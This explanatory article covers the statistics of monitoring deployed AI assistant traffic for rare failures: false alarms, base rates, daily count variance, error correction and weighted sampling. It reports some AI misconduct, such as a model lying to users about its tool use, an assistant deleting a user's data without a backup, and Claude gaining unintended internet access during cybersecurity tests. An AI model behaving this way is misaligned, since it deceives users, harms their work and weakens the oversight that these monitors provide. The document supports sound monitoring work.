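# Alarm thresholds and false alarms when detecting rare failures in high-volume AI traffic

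## What does it mean to watch AI traffic for rare failures?

After releasing an AI assistant, companies keep checking its conversations with the public. They want to find conversations in which the assistant did something it should not have, such as helping with a scam or encouraging a suicidal user, and to notice when these become more common. Engineers call the whole stream of conversations "traffic". Serious failures tend to be a tiny share of traffic, but there is so much traffic that they can still be numerous.

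OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT in December 2026. The best public figure for daily messages is older: in August 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, Samaa TV relayed the company's count of more than three billion user messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs in one message per million occurs 3,000 times a day. Testing before release is a poor way to find such things. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed old ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often it would misbehave, and they concede that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance is about one in ten.)

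In an imaginary service with 100 million conversations a day, a failure that affects one conversation in a million happens about 100 times a day, and a failure that affects one in 100 million happens about once a day. Every rate given for this service is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### One conversation, from log to alarm

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request didn't make clear whether to delete certain cells or entire rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows, without a backup, and the user came back to report that all their data was gone. Suppose the same exchange takes place on the imaginary service.

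The service logs the conversation. Some traffic drops out at this point. Williams and colleagues, for instance, used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data, and they excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic and any conversation with a file attached. If the Excel user had uploaded the spreadsheet, a pipeline with those rules would have excluded the conversation and missed the problem.

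An automatic detector then scores the contents of the log. Some detectors are classifiers, models that output only numbers. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives each user request and each assistant response 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per category of harm. By default, it flags an item if any score reaches 0.5. Other detectors are judges, language models that score or label the outputs of an AI system. Sheahan's judges search for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, reason about whether the assistant caused it, and grade each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe). A judge like this is more likely to catch the mistake in the macro. A classifier for harmful content would probably give clumsy code a low score, and the mistake only becomes visible after the user runs the code and complains.

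Judges that reason at length also cost more per conversation, so a service may want to run them on only a sample. If the imaginary service has a judge read 1% of its traffic, that sample will contain about one of the 100 daily cases of a one-in-a-million failure. Ovalle and colleagues say their classifier has to be cheap enough to run on every conversation because conversation logs are so large.

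If the score passes a threshold, the detector flags the conversation as possibly containing a failure. A human reviewer then reads the conversation and decides whether it does. Reviewers can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses in mental health conversations agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

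When the day ends, a program counts the confirmed failures of each kind and compares each count with the usual number. If a count is higher than chance readily explains, the program raises a rate alarm, a signal that the frequency of that failure across traffic has changed. The Excel conversation affects the alarm only by adding one to the count.

### Finding cases and noticing change

Flags and rate alarms serve different tasks, and a detector can be good for one and bad for the other. Every missed case matters to someone who wants to find individual bad conversations, in order to help a user or understand a bug. Someone who wants to know whether failures have become more common can use a detector that misses half of them, as long as that fraction stays the same. Changing the detector makes the comparison unreliable. If the imaginary service replaces a detector that catches 40% of failures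 with one that catches 80%, its count of caught failures doubles even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its mental health figures, saying that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools evolve.

Sheahan's work belongs mostly to the first task. Williams and colleagues took on the second, so they kept their graders (judges with a fixed prompt for each type of failure) unchanged and ran them on live traffic after each release. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lies about tools, in which the model deceives the user about its tool use, rose from 65.0 to 206.8 cases per 100,000 assistant turns (single replies). Disallowed self-harm content fell from about 5 to 3.7. The researchers measured these changes against the older model's rate, which served as the baseline, the failure rate treated as normal. A reviewer reading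 flagged conversations one at a time would have seen lies about tools under both models and could easily have missed that they had tripled.

### Ten thousand conversations

The basic terms of detection can all be defined with one small table. It covers 10,000 hypothetical conversations, 100 of which contain a failure. Rare failures are far less common than that, but this rate keeps the numbers whole.

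| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contains a failure | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the true share of conversations that contain the failure: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of real failures that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Machine learning papers usually call it recall.
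- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless conversations that the detector flags: 495 of 9,900, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are real failures: 80 of 575, or about 14%.

People often mix up the last two. In this table, 86% of the flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is 5%, and precision gets much worse as failures get rarer.

When a detector outputs a score, its operator can trade misses against false positives by moving the threshold. Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the safe items in their benchmark. Under that limit, their classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general-purpose model, had nearly matched it on requests at default settings (88.5% against 88.8% on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity), but caught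 only 46.6% of harmful requests under the limit. They explain that a reasoning model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to raise the threshold without losing real violations along with the false positives. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide how many violations a model catches when false positives must be kept low. A threshold that flags 5% of safe benchmark items may also flag a different share of safe live traffic, and Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds on a labeled sample of their own conversations.

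### Why daily counts jump around

Suppose each of $N$ conversations fails with the same small probability $p$, independently of all the others. Williams and colleagues make essentially this assumption when they score their forecasts, treating each sampled turn as a separate trial. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k)=\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

Its mean is $Np$, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is $Np(1-p)$. When $p$ is one in a million, $1-p$ is 0.999999, so the variance is almost equal to the mean.

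The formula gets simpler too. Write $\lambda$ for the mean $Np$. When $N$ is huge and $k$ is small beside it, $\binom{N}{k}p^k$ comes very close to $\lambda^k/k!$ and $(1-p)^{N-k}$ comes very close to $e^{-\lambda}$, which leaves the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The Poisson distribution has only one parameter, the average daily count $\lambda$. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so anyone who knows the average also knows how much the count should vary from day to day when nothing has changed.

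For the one-in-a-million failure on the imaginary service, $\lambda$ is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, so about 95% of days have between 80 and 120 failures. If the rate doubles, the count rises to around 200, and the change is obvious the same day. For the one-in-100-million failure, $\lambda$ is 1. About 37% of days have no failures, another 37% have one, and 8% have three or more, so about 29 days a year have at least three even when the rate hasn't changed. If this rate doubles, a typical day has two failures, but more than a quarter of days already had at least two. One day's count can't show whether the rate has doubled, so methods such as control charts pool the evidence over time.

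The Poisson model still holds when the detector misses failures at random. If failures average 100 a day and the detector catches a random 80% of them, the number caught each day follows a Poisson distribution with mean 80.

Dependence between failures makes the daily count vary more than the Poisson model predicts. Suppose the 100 daily failures come from about 20 users, each of whom finds a prompt that breaks the assistant and tries it five times. The mean is still 100. But the number of such users has variance 20, and each contributes five failures, so the variance of the total is $5^2 \times 20 = 500$, for a standard deviation of 22. A day with 130 failures would be three standard deviations above the mean under the Poisson model, but it is fairly ordinary here. Failure rates also drift over time. In the GPT-5 data of Williams and colleagues, the rate for the median category varied more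 within one model's deployment than between successive deployments, although changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions the company gives the model) complicate that comparison. It seems safest to treat the Poisson variance as a minimum that real traffic will usually exceed.

### A rate per what?

A failure rate of "one in a million" is meaningless without a unit. ChatGPT's storage system handles 22 million requests per second, according to OpenAI's *Rapidly scaling online storage to serve over 1 billion ChatGPT users*, so one failure per million requests would mean 22 failures every second. Storage requests aren't a realistic unit for counting failures, but the realistic ones (messages, conversations, users and agent runs) also give very different failure counts.

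OpenAI's 2025 mental health figures are given as shares of both users and messages. They measure signs of distress in users rather than model failures, but the same arithmetic applies. In a given week, about 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicide, they were 0.15% and 0.05%, but these two aren't directly comparable because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure includes only explicit ones.

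The share of users is higher than the share of messages because a single message in the week is enough to count its sender. The gap is smaller when the messages are bunched, with the same users sending several each. Three billion messages a day from 700 million weekly users is roughly 30 messages per user per week. If the 0.01% of messages had been scattered at random, about 0.3% of users would have sent one. OpenAI's estimate was 0.07%, so an affected user probably sent around four in the week (the rounding in "0.01%" allows anything from two to six). This bunching inflates the variance of a daily count, and counting users instead of messages removes much of the extra variance.

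Users are an awkward unit for other reasons too. One person can have several accounts or devices, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's own study acknowledges duplicate counting. OpenAI also reported in June 2026 that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. If a rare failure's rate per message stayed constant, its daily rate per user would rise by about half, and a monitor that tracks this rate would raise an alarm even though the model had not changed.

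The imaginary service counts conversations, so a flag, a review and a daily count can all refer to the same object. Counting this way also suits failures that no single message reveals. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". A detector that scores messages in isolation could therefore pass every one of them. The weakness is that conversations vary in length. OpenAI has found its safeguards less reliable in long exchanges, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade, so a shift toward longer conversations could raise the failure rate per conversation with no update to the model.

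A failure is more likely in an agent run than in a single step, because a run is one task that an AI system carries out over many steps. Williams and colleagues note that a typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which could delete a file or leak a password. If a run has 300 calls and each call independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about one run in 3,300 contains a failure. The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of traffic. Inside OpenAI, work through its agent Codex accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens (the word fragments a model writes), by the company's own count, so a per-token failure rate for its internal use would almost entirely reflect agents.

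## Why are most alerts about rare failures false?

In the table of 10,000 conversations, one in 100 contained a failure, and 86% of the flags from a detector with a 5% false-positive rate were false. Serious failures in AI traffic are often thousands of times rarer. Harmless conversations then outnumber failures so heavily that even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more flags than the failures could. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the exact proportion of flags that are false.

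### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Write $\pi$ for prevalence, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false-positive rate, and pick a conversation at random. The chance that it contains a failure and the detector flags it is $\pi s$. The chance that it is harmless and the detector flags it anyway is $(1-\pi)f$. Every flag is one or the other, so precision is the first as a share of the total:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

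With the numbers from the table, that is $0.008/(0.008+0.0495)$, or about 14%, which matches 80 out of 575.

The same result is easier to think about as odds, meaning the chance that a conversation contains a failure divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\text{odds after a flag}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{s}{f}$$

The detector's quality affects the odds that an alert is true only through $s/f$, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The only other factor is how common the failure is.

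Suppose one in 100,000 conversations on the imaginary service contains a particular failure. At 100 million conversations a day, that makes 1,000 failures a day. Suppose also that the detector has a sensitivity of 94% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The prevalence is invented, but the other two numbers come from figures that Anthropic published for its own traffic, and they need some interpretation, which comes below. The detector flags 940 of the 1,000 failures and 1% of the 99,999,000 harmless conversations, which is 999,990. Precision is 940 out of 1,000,930, or 0.094%, so a reviewer would have to read about 1,065 flagged conversations to find one real failure.

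A flag is as likely to be right as wrong when there are equal numbers of true and false flags. This requires $f=\pi s/(1-\pi)$, or about 0.0000094, which is one false flag per 106,000 harmless conversations. Sensitivity is 94% throughout the table, so every row has 940 true flags a day.

| False-positive rate | False flags per day | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 999,990 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
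| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.6% |
| 1 in 106,000 | 940 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 90% |

Raising sensitivity barely improves precision here. A detector that caught all 1,000 failures and kept its 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of only 0.1%. A detector that starts at 94% sensitivity can gain at most 6 percentage points, while its false-positive rate could in principle fall by several orders of magnitude. In practice, raising the threshold to reduce false positives would also reduce sensitivity somewhat.

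### Where the 94% and the 1% come from

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used on its assistant, Claude, since June 2026. After Claude responds to a user, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

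The method needs little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the extra computation at under 2%, whereas a separate safety model that rereads everything can use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier is a prompted model that also makes mistakes, so these percentages measure agreement with another detector. The share of real failures that self-assessment catches could be quite different.

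Agreement with a reference classifier is a weaker measure of a detector's accuracy when more of the reference's flags are false. If the imaginary service's reference catches 900 of the 1,000 daily failures and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, it produces about 10,900 flags a day, of which about 10,000 are false. A second detector that agrees with 78% of these flags shares about 8,500 of them. Those 8,500 could include all 900 real failures, or none, since there are enough false flags to account for the whole overlap. Neither extreme is likely, but they can't be ruled out from the agreement figure alone. This is less of a problem for a broad category such as "potentially harmful", where harmful conversations may be common enough for most of the reference's flags to be correct.

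Training may also have raised the agreement. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic used examples from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to teach Claude to assess itself, and later rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. If the reference classifier runs on Mythos Preview or a similar model, Claude would have learned some of the classifier's mistakes along with its correct judgments.

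The 1% false positive rate is more reliable than the 94% sensitivity. If the researchers counted a false positive whenever self-assessment flagged something the reference had passed, some of these "errors" were real failures that the reference had missed. Zhang and colleagues do report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods didn't identify. But when failures are rare, correcting for this barely changes the false positive rate. In the example above, the reference misses 100 failures a day, compared with a million false flags. The low precision in that example therefore doesn't depend on whether 94% is the right sensitivity.

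凤凰网 reports that Anthropic tried the method on models of four sizes, and that at a 1% false-positive rate the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. On the imaginary service, the largest model would find about six times as many violations as the smallest, but precision would rise only from 0.016% to 0.096%, so more than 99.9% of alerts would still be false.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

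Computer security ran into this problem in the 1990s. Intrusion detection systems search a network's logs for signs of a break-in, and designers had tended to worry about the attacks they missed. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate was the real limit on performance, contrary to earlier belief. (Axelsson's "alarms" mark single events, so they correspond to flags rather than to rate alarms.)

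The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how common the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because healthy people far outnumber sick people.

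The paper then applies the same reasoning to a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Axelsson assumed that it produces a million log records a day and has at most two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about 10 records. About 2 in every 100,000 records are therefore evidence of an attack. This is twice the prevalence in the worked example, and the requirements are similar. Even with perfect detection, the system needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At that false alarm rate, a more realistic detection rate of 70% lowers the share to 58%. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only around 2% of alarms are genuine, even if the system detects every intrusion.

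In that last case, grouping the records into events of 10 leaves 100,000 events a day, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms. One security officer might get through them, but Axelsson worried that the officer would stop trying. No experiments on this existed for intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting a warning device well before half its alarms are false. Attackers can exploit this. Axelsson cites old security advice that the time to try to get around a building's alarm system is during normal operation, when staff are more used to false alarms and less likely to react if the intruder sets off the alarm.

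A conversation that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, but mostly because failures are so rare. On the imaginary service, the 99 million unflagged conversations include 60 failures, or about one in 1.65 million. Even without the detector, a conversation picked at random would be 99.999% likely to be harmless.

### Do Axelsson's assumptions hold for AI traffic?

Axelsson's calculation covers one detector, treats each event separately and keeps the prevalence fixed. The precision formula doesn't require independent events, because averages add up whether or not the events are related. If all 1,000 daily failures came from one user, the expected precision would still be 0.094%, but the shared source would change how much a reviewer can learn by looking at several flags together.

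Suppose the imaginary service has 10 million accounts with 10 conversations a day each, and all 1,000 failures come from 100 accounts that produce nothing but failures. The service reviews an account only when the detector flags three or more of its conversations in a day. Nearly all the 100 bad accounts are sent to review. If false flags fall at random, a harmless account has about one chance in 8,800 of getting three or more, so about 1,100 harmless accounts are sent to review too. About 8% of the accounts under review are therefore bad, while only 0.094% of the flagged conversations are failures.

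False flags tend to cluster on certain accounts, though. A crime novelist, for example, may trigger the detector repeatedly. Suppose one account in 1,000 is harmless but draws flags on half its conversations. These accounts produce only 5% of false flags, but about 9,450 of the accounts reach three flags a day, and the share of reviewed accounts that are bad falls to just under 1%. Grouping flags by account still helps, but by a factor of 10 instead of more than 80.

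According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the day's flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a single day to the safety team. One investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer. A service that groups flags this way has to allow for the size of each account, since a harmless customer with 100,000 conversations a day would collect about 1,000 false flags at a 1% false-positive rate.

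A second detector can help in a similar way. If it has the same 94% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, its flag multiplies the odds of a real failure by 94 again. About 8% of the conversations that both detectors flag are then real failures, and together the two still catch 88% of failures. But two language models that read the same conversation are likely to make the same mistakes. If the second detector also flags half of the harmless conversations that the first wrongly flagged, half a million false flags remain, and precision less than doubles. A useful second detector has to differ from the first, perhaps by seeing more context.

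A detector's false-positive rate can rise suddenly when the traffic changes, even if the detector stays the same. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile, and ran it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes many flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The false flags were easier to dismiss as a group than one at a time because they had a common cause.

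### Precision on test sets and in live traffic

Prevalence varies most between the test set and live traffic. Developers usually include many harmful examples in a test set so that they can measure sensitivity. If half the conversations in a test are failures, a detector with 94% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 98.9%. On the imaginary service, the same detector would have a precision of 0.094%.

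The nuclear classifier's test was even less like real traffic. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of harmful queries, had no false positives and was 96.2% accurate overall. These figures are consistent only if about 73% of the test queries were harmful, whereas Anthropic describes such conversations as rare in practice. The lack of false positives also isn't strong evidence of a low false-positive rate, because the test had only hundreds of prompts. If there were 500, about 135 were benign, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts would have had a one-in-four chance of flagging none of them. A test of that size can't confirm a false-positive rate of 1 in 106,000.

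In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card, a document on how a model was built and how well it performs, for its classifier of child sexual abuse images. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, a nonprofit that integrated the classifier into its free safety software, welcomes the card's explanation of why precision can look very different on real-world traffic than on a held-out evaluation set.

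The live results that OpenAI announced are relative, so they don't show what share of flagged images contained abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this is the same result restated, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1.9. Precision could have risen from 1% to 1.9%, or from 40% to 77%. Either increase would help reviewers, who would check about half as many flagged images to find about as many abusive ones.

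Two companies that tested the classifier early gave absolute figures. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while invideo AI said that one flagged case in four led to a ban. We can learn little about the classifier from this difference, because high-confidence flags are the most likely to be right, a ban is a different test from a reviewer's confirmation, and the two companies may receive very different images. Still, 72% is far higher than 0.1%. Most of a detector's flags can be correct if the material is common enough in the traffic it scans, or if it flags only the clearest cases.

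Sensitivity can also vary between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed about 39% of the abuse images in one group and 10–16% in the others. When most flags are false, this gap would hardly affect overall precision, so precision alone wouldn't reveal it.

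### Is a detector with 0.1% precision useless?

A detector whose alerts are mostly false would be useless if the only choices were to believe every flag or to ignore them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, and ignoring them defeats the purpose of having a detector. The paper proposes a policy that sets a waiting time before the response.

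The detector in the worked example is still a good first filter, even though 99.9% of the conversations it flags are harmless. It discards 99% of the traffic and keeps 94% of the failures, so a flagged conversation is about 94 times as likely to contain a failure as one chosen at random. A reviewer would need to read about 1,065 flagged conversations on average to find one failure, compared with 100,000 chosen at random.

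It isn't good enough for human reviewers by itself. At one minute per conversation, reviewing a million flags a day would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. Something cheaper than a person has to read the flagged conversations first, and deciding how to arrange the stages is part of choosing the thresholds.

Anthropic used a filter with far lower precision when it searched its records for cases like four known incidents in which Claude, during cybersecurity tests, had access to the open internet by mistake. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed all of them. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Measured against incidents that serious, the first scan was right about once in 2.3 million flags, but it still did its job, because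 a model could read everything it flagged. (Finding the four again is only weak evidence that the scans would catch unknown incidents, which might leave different traces.)

Low precision is a bigger problem when a service wants to track how often a failure occurs. If the failure rate on the imaginary service doubles, the detector produces about 940 extra flags a day. The daily total is about a million, with a standard deviation of about 1,000 under the Poisson model, so the doubling is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.001% would add about as many flags. To base a rate alarm on these flags, the service first has to check a sample of them and correct the count for the detector's errors.

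The precision a detector needs also depends on what happens after a flag. Sending a harmless conversation to a second model takes only a little computing time. OpenAI's new warnings in ChatGPT have much more serious consequences. Newsroom America reports that when a user tries to find child abuse material, the company will remove the flagged conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours. If the imaginary service did this using a detector with 0.094% precision, it would interrupt about a million harmless conversations a day to stop 940 harmful ones.

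## How can the true failure rate be estimated from imperfect flags?

A flag count includes false flags and leaves out missed failures, so it can be far higher than the true number of failures, as in the last section's example, or lower. To estimate the true failure rate from flags, a service has to either know how often its detector makes each kind of mistake or have people label enough conversations that it doesn't need to know.

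### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Medical screening has the same problem, and the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It uses specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive it for judges. Write $c$ for specificity, with $\pi$ for prevalence and $s$ for sensitivity as before. The flag rate $p$ is the sum of the true flags and the false ones:

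$$p = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate. When failures are rare, the two rates are nearly equal, so a small error in either one causes a large error in the estimate.

Suppose the imaginary service flags 0.12% of its traffic, or 120,000 conversations a day, with a sensitivity of 80%. If the false-positive rate is 0.10%, the prevalence is 0.025%, or 25,000 failures a day. If the false-positive rate is 0.11%, the prevalence is half that. At 0.12% the estimate is zero, and above that it is negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls a negative prevalence meaningless.

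One common fix is to replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when it uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers are similar. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs in a labeled set, so any flag rate below 3.2% gave an estimated prevalence of zero. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%, so a zero from this rule means only that the prevalence can't be distinguished from zero with this judge.

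Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.10% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 380,000 labeled harmless conversations. Labeling a random sample of the flags requires far fewer labels. If the prevalence is 0.025%, one flag in six is real, and 1,000 labeled flags will contain about 167 failures. If the prevalence is half that and the number of flags is the same, they will contain about 83. A thousand labels are enough to tell these cases apart, but the service still has to divide the estimated number of flagged failures by the detector's sensitivity to account for the failures it missed. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the 5,000 failures missed each day are scattered among almost 100 million unflagged conversations.

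The false-positive rate matters much less when failures are common. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) consider a judge that reports defects in 10% of cases and catches only 20% of real defects. The true defect rate is 50% if the judge has perfect specificity and 47% if its specificity is 99%. On the imaginary service, a specificity of 99% would produce eight times as many flags from false positives alone as the service actually gets in total.

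The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates on the labeled set hold for all the traffic. This assumption fails if the judge changes over time or if the labeled cases are unusually easy or hard.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated rates of 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users for psychosis or mania and 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent. Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied these rates by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time to get 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of cases.

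The announcement doesn't give the detector's error rates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the two percentages were uncorrected flag rates from a detector that catches 80% of affected users. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then give these numbers of people:

| Assumed false-positive rate among users | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 600,000 | 1,400,000 |
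| 0.03% | 400,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 0.05% | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |

The estimate for the rarer condition is more sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. It falls by two-thirds from the top row to the bottom, while the other estimate falls by less than a third. The assumed rates are also very low for a count of users. At roughly 30 messages per user per week, a detector that wrongly flags one message in 100,000 would wrongly flag about 0.03% of users each week if its mistakes fell at random.

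OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but doesn't revise the percentages. If they still held for the 1.2 billion users of December 2026, they would come to 840,000 and 1.8 million people. That assumption is very uncertain, since both the users and the measurement tools may have changed. OpenAI's tests before release can't show whether the percentages still hold. OpenAI explains in its system card for GPT-5.1 that these tests focus on conversations "closer to a 'worst case'", whereas measurements on live traffic can track how common the risks are.

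### Random and weighted samples

A service can avoid the detector's errors by drawing conversations at random and having people label them. The share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of prevalence, so it is right on average over many samples. Its precision depends on how many failures the sample contains, and a margin of about ±20% requires about 100. Finding that many means labeling 400,000 conversations if the prevalence is 0.025%, or 100 million, the service's entire traffic for a day, if it is one in a million. A smaller sample might contain no failures, which would give only an upper limit on the rate.

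The labels have to be very accurate too. If reviewers wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless conversations as failures, a true rate of 0.025% will look like 0.125%. Reviewers also miss defects. When Zhang, Wang and Lei had two annotators label the same 80 conversations independently, one reported 15 defects and the other 9. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked.

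Weighted sampling finds more failures with the same number of labels. The service gives suspicious conversations a higher chance of selection, records that chance, and counts each failure it finds as one divided by that chance. Suppose the imaginary service labels 5,000 of its 120,000 flagged conversations and 5,000 of the rest. Each labeled conversation then represents 24 conversations if it was flagged and about 20,000 if it wasn't. The sample will contain about 830 failures, compared with two or three in a uniform sample of 10,000.

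Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has measured harmful content this way every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. An item's chance of being sampled rises with its views and its risk score from Pinterest's safety models. Pinterest gives new items without a score a typical one, such as the day's median, and adds a small constant to every score so that low-scoring items can still be sampled.

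A language model that can read both images and text then labels the sampled items. The risk score affects which items are sampled, but dividing by the chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased, so a worse score only makes it noisier. When Pinterest changes its scoring model, it runs the old and new scores side by side and checks that the two estimates agree within statistical uncertainty.

In three policy areas, the weighted samples contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. Pinterest uses between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, depending on the area, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting relative changes of 5.0–6.5%. It alerts an engineer when a weekly shift exceeds the limit for that area.

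Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, but they must be far above one in a million. Under the paper's approximation for comparing two weeks, detecting changes that small requires each day's sample to be about as informative as 500 to 900 violations. For a one-in-a-million failure, 100,000 labels would yield only about one violation, even if weighting increased the yield elevenfold. A more accurate score could increase it further.

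Dividing by the chance of selection doesn't correct wrong labels. If 0.05% of views go to violating content and the language model wrongly marks another 0.1% as violations, the estimate will be about 0.15%. Dobi and colleagues report that the model comes close to human reviewers on examples labeled by policy experts, with accuracy within about 3.2% and an F1 score within about 0.5%, but neither figure shows how often it marks acceptable content as violating. They describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option, though Pinterest leaves its main figure uncorrected and tracks the labeler's error rates separately. They also say that in many areas, labeling decisions and changes in topic affect the daily figures more than sampling error does, in which case more labels won't help much.

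### Prediction-powered inference

The methods described so far either correct the detector's count or use its output to choose what people should label. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages an automated score over all the traffic, then corrects that average with a small set of trusted labels.

glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistics library, simulates an assistant that makes things up in 28% of its conversations. A judge scores 100 conversations a week, and its average runs 10 percentage points too high. People label 20 of the 100, chosen at random. The judge reports about 38% overall, but on the labeled conversations its average is about 10 points above the human one, so the method subtracts 10 points. With only 20 labels, the size of this correction varies a lot from week to week.

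*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form:

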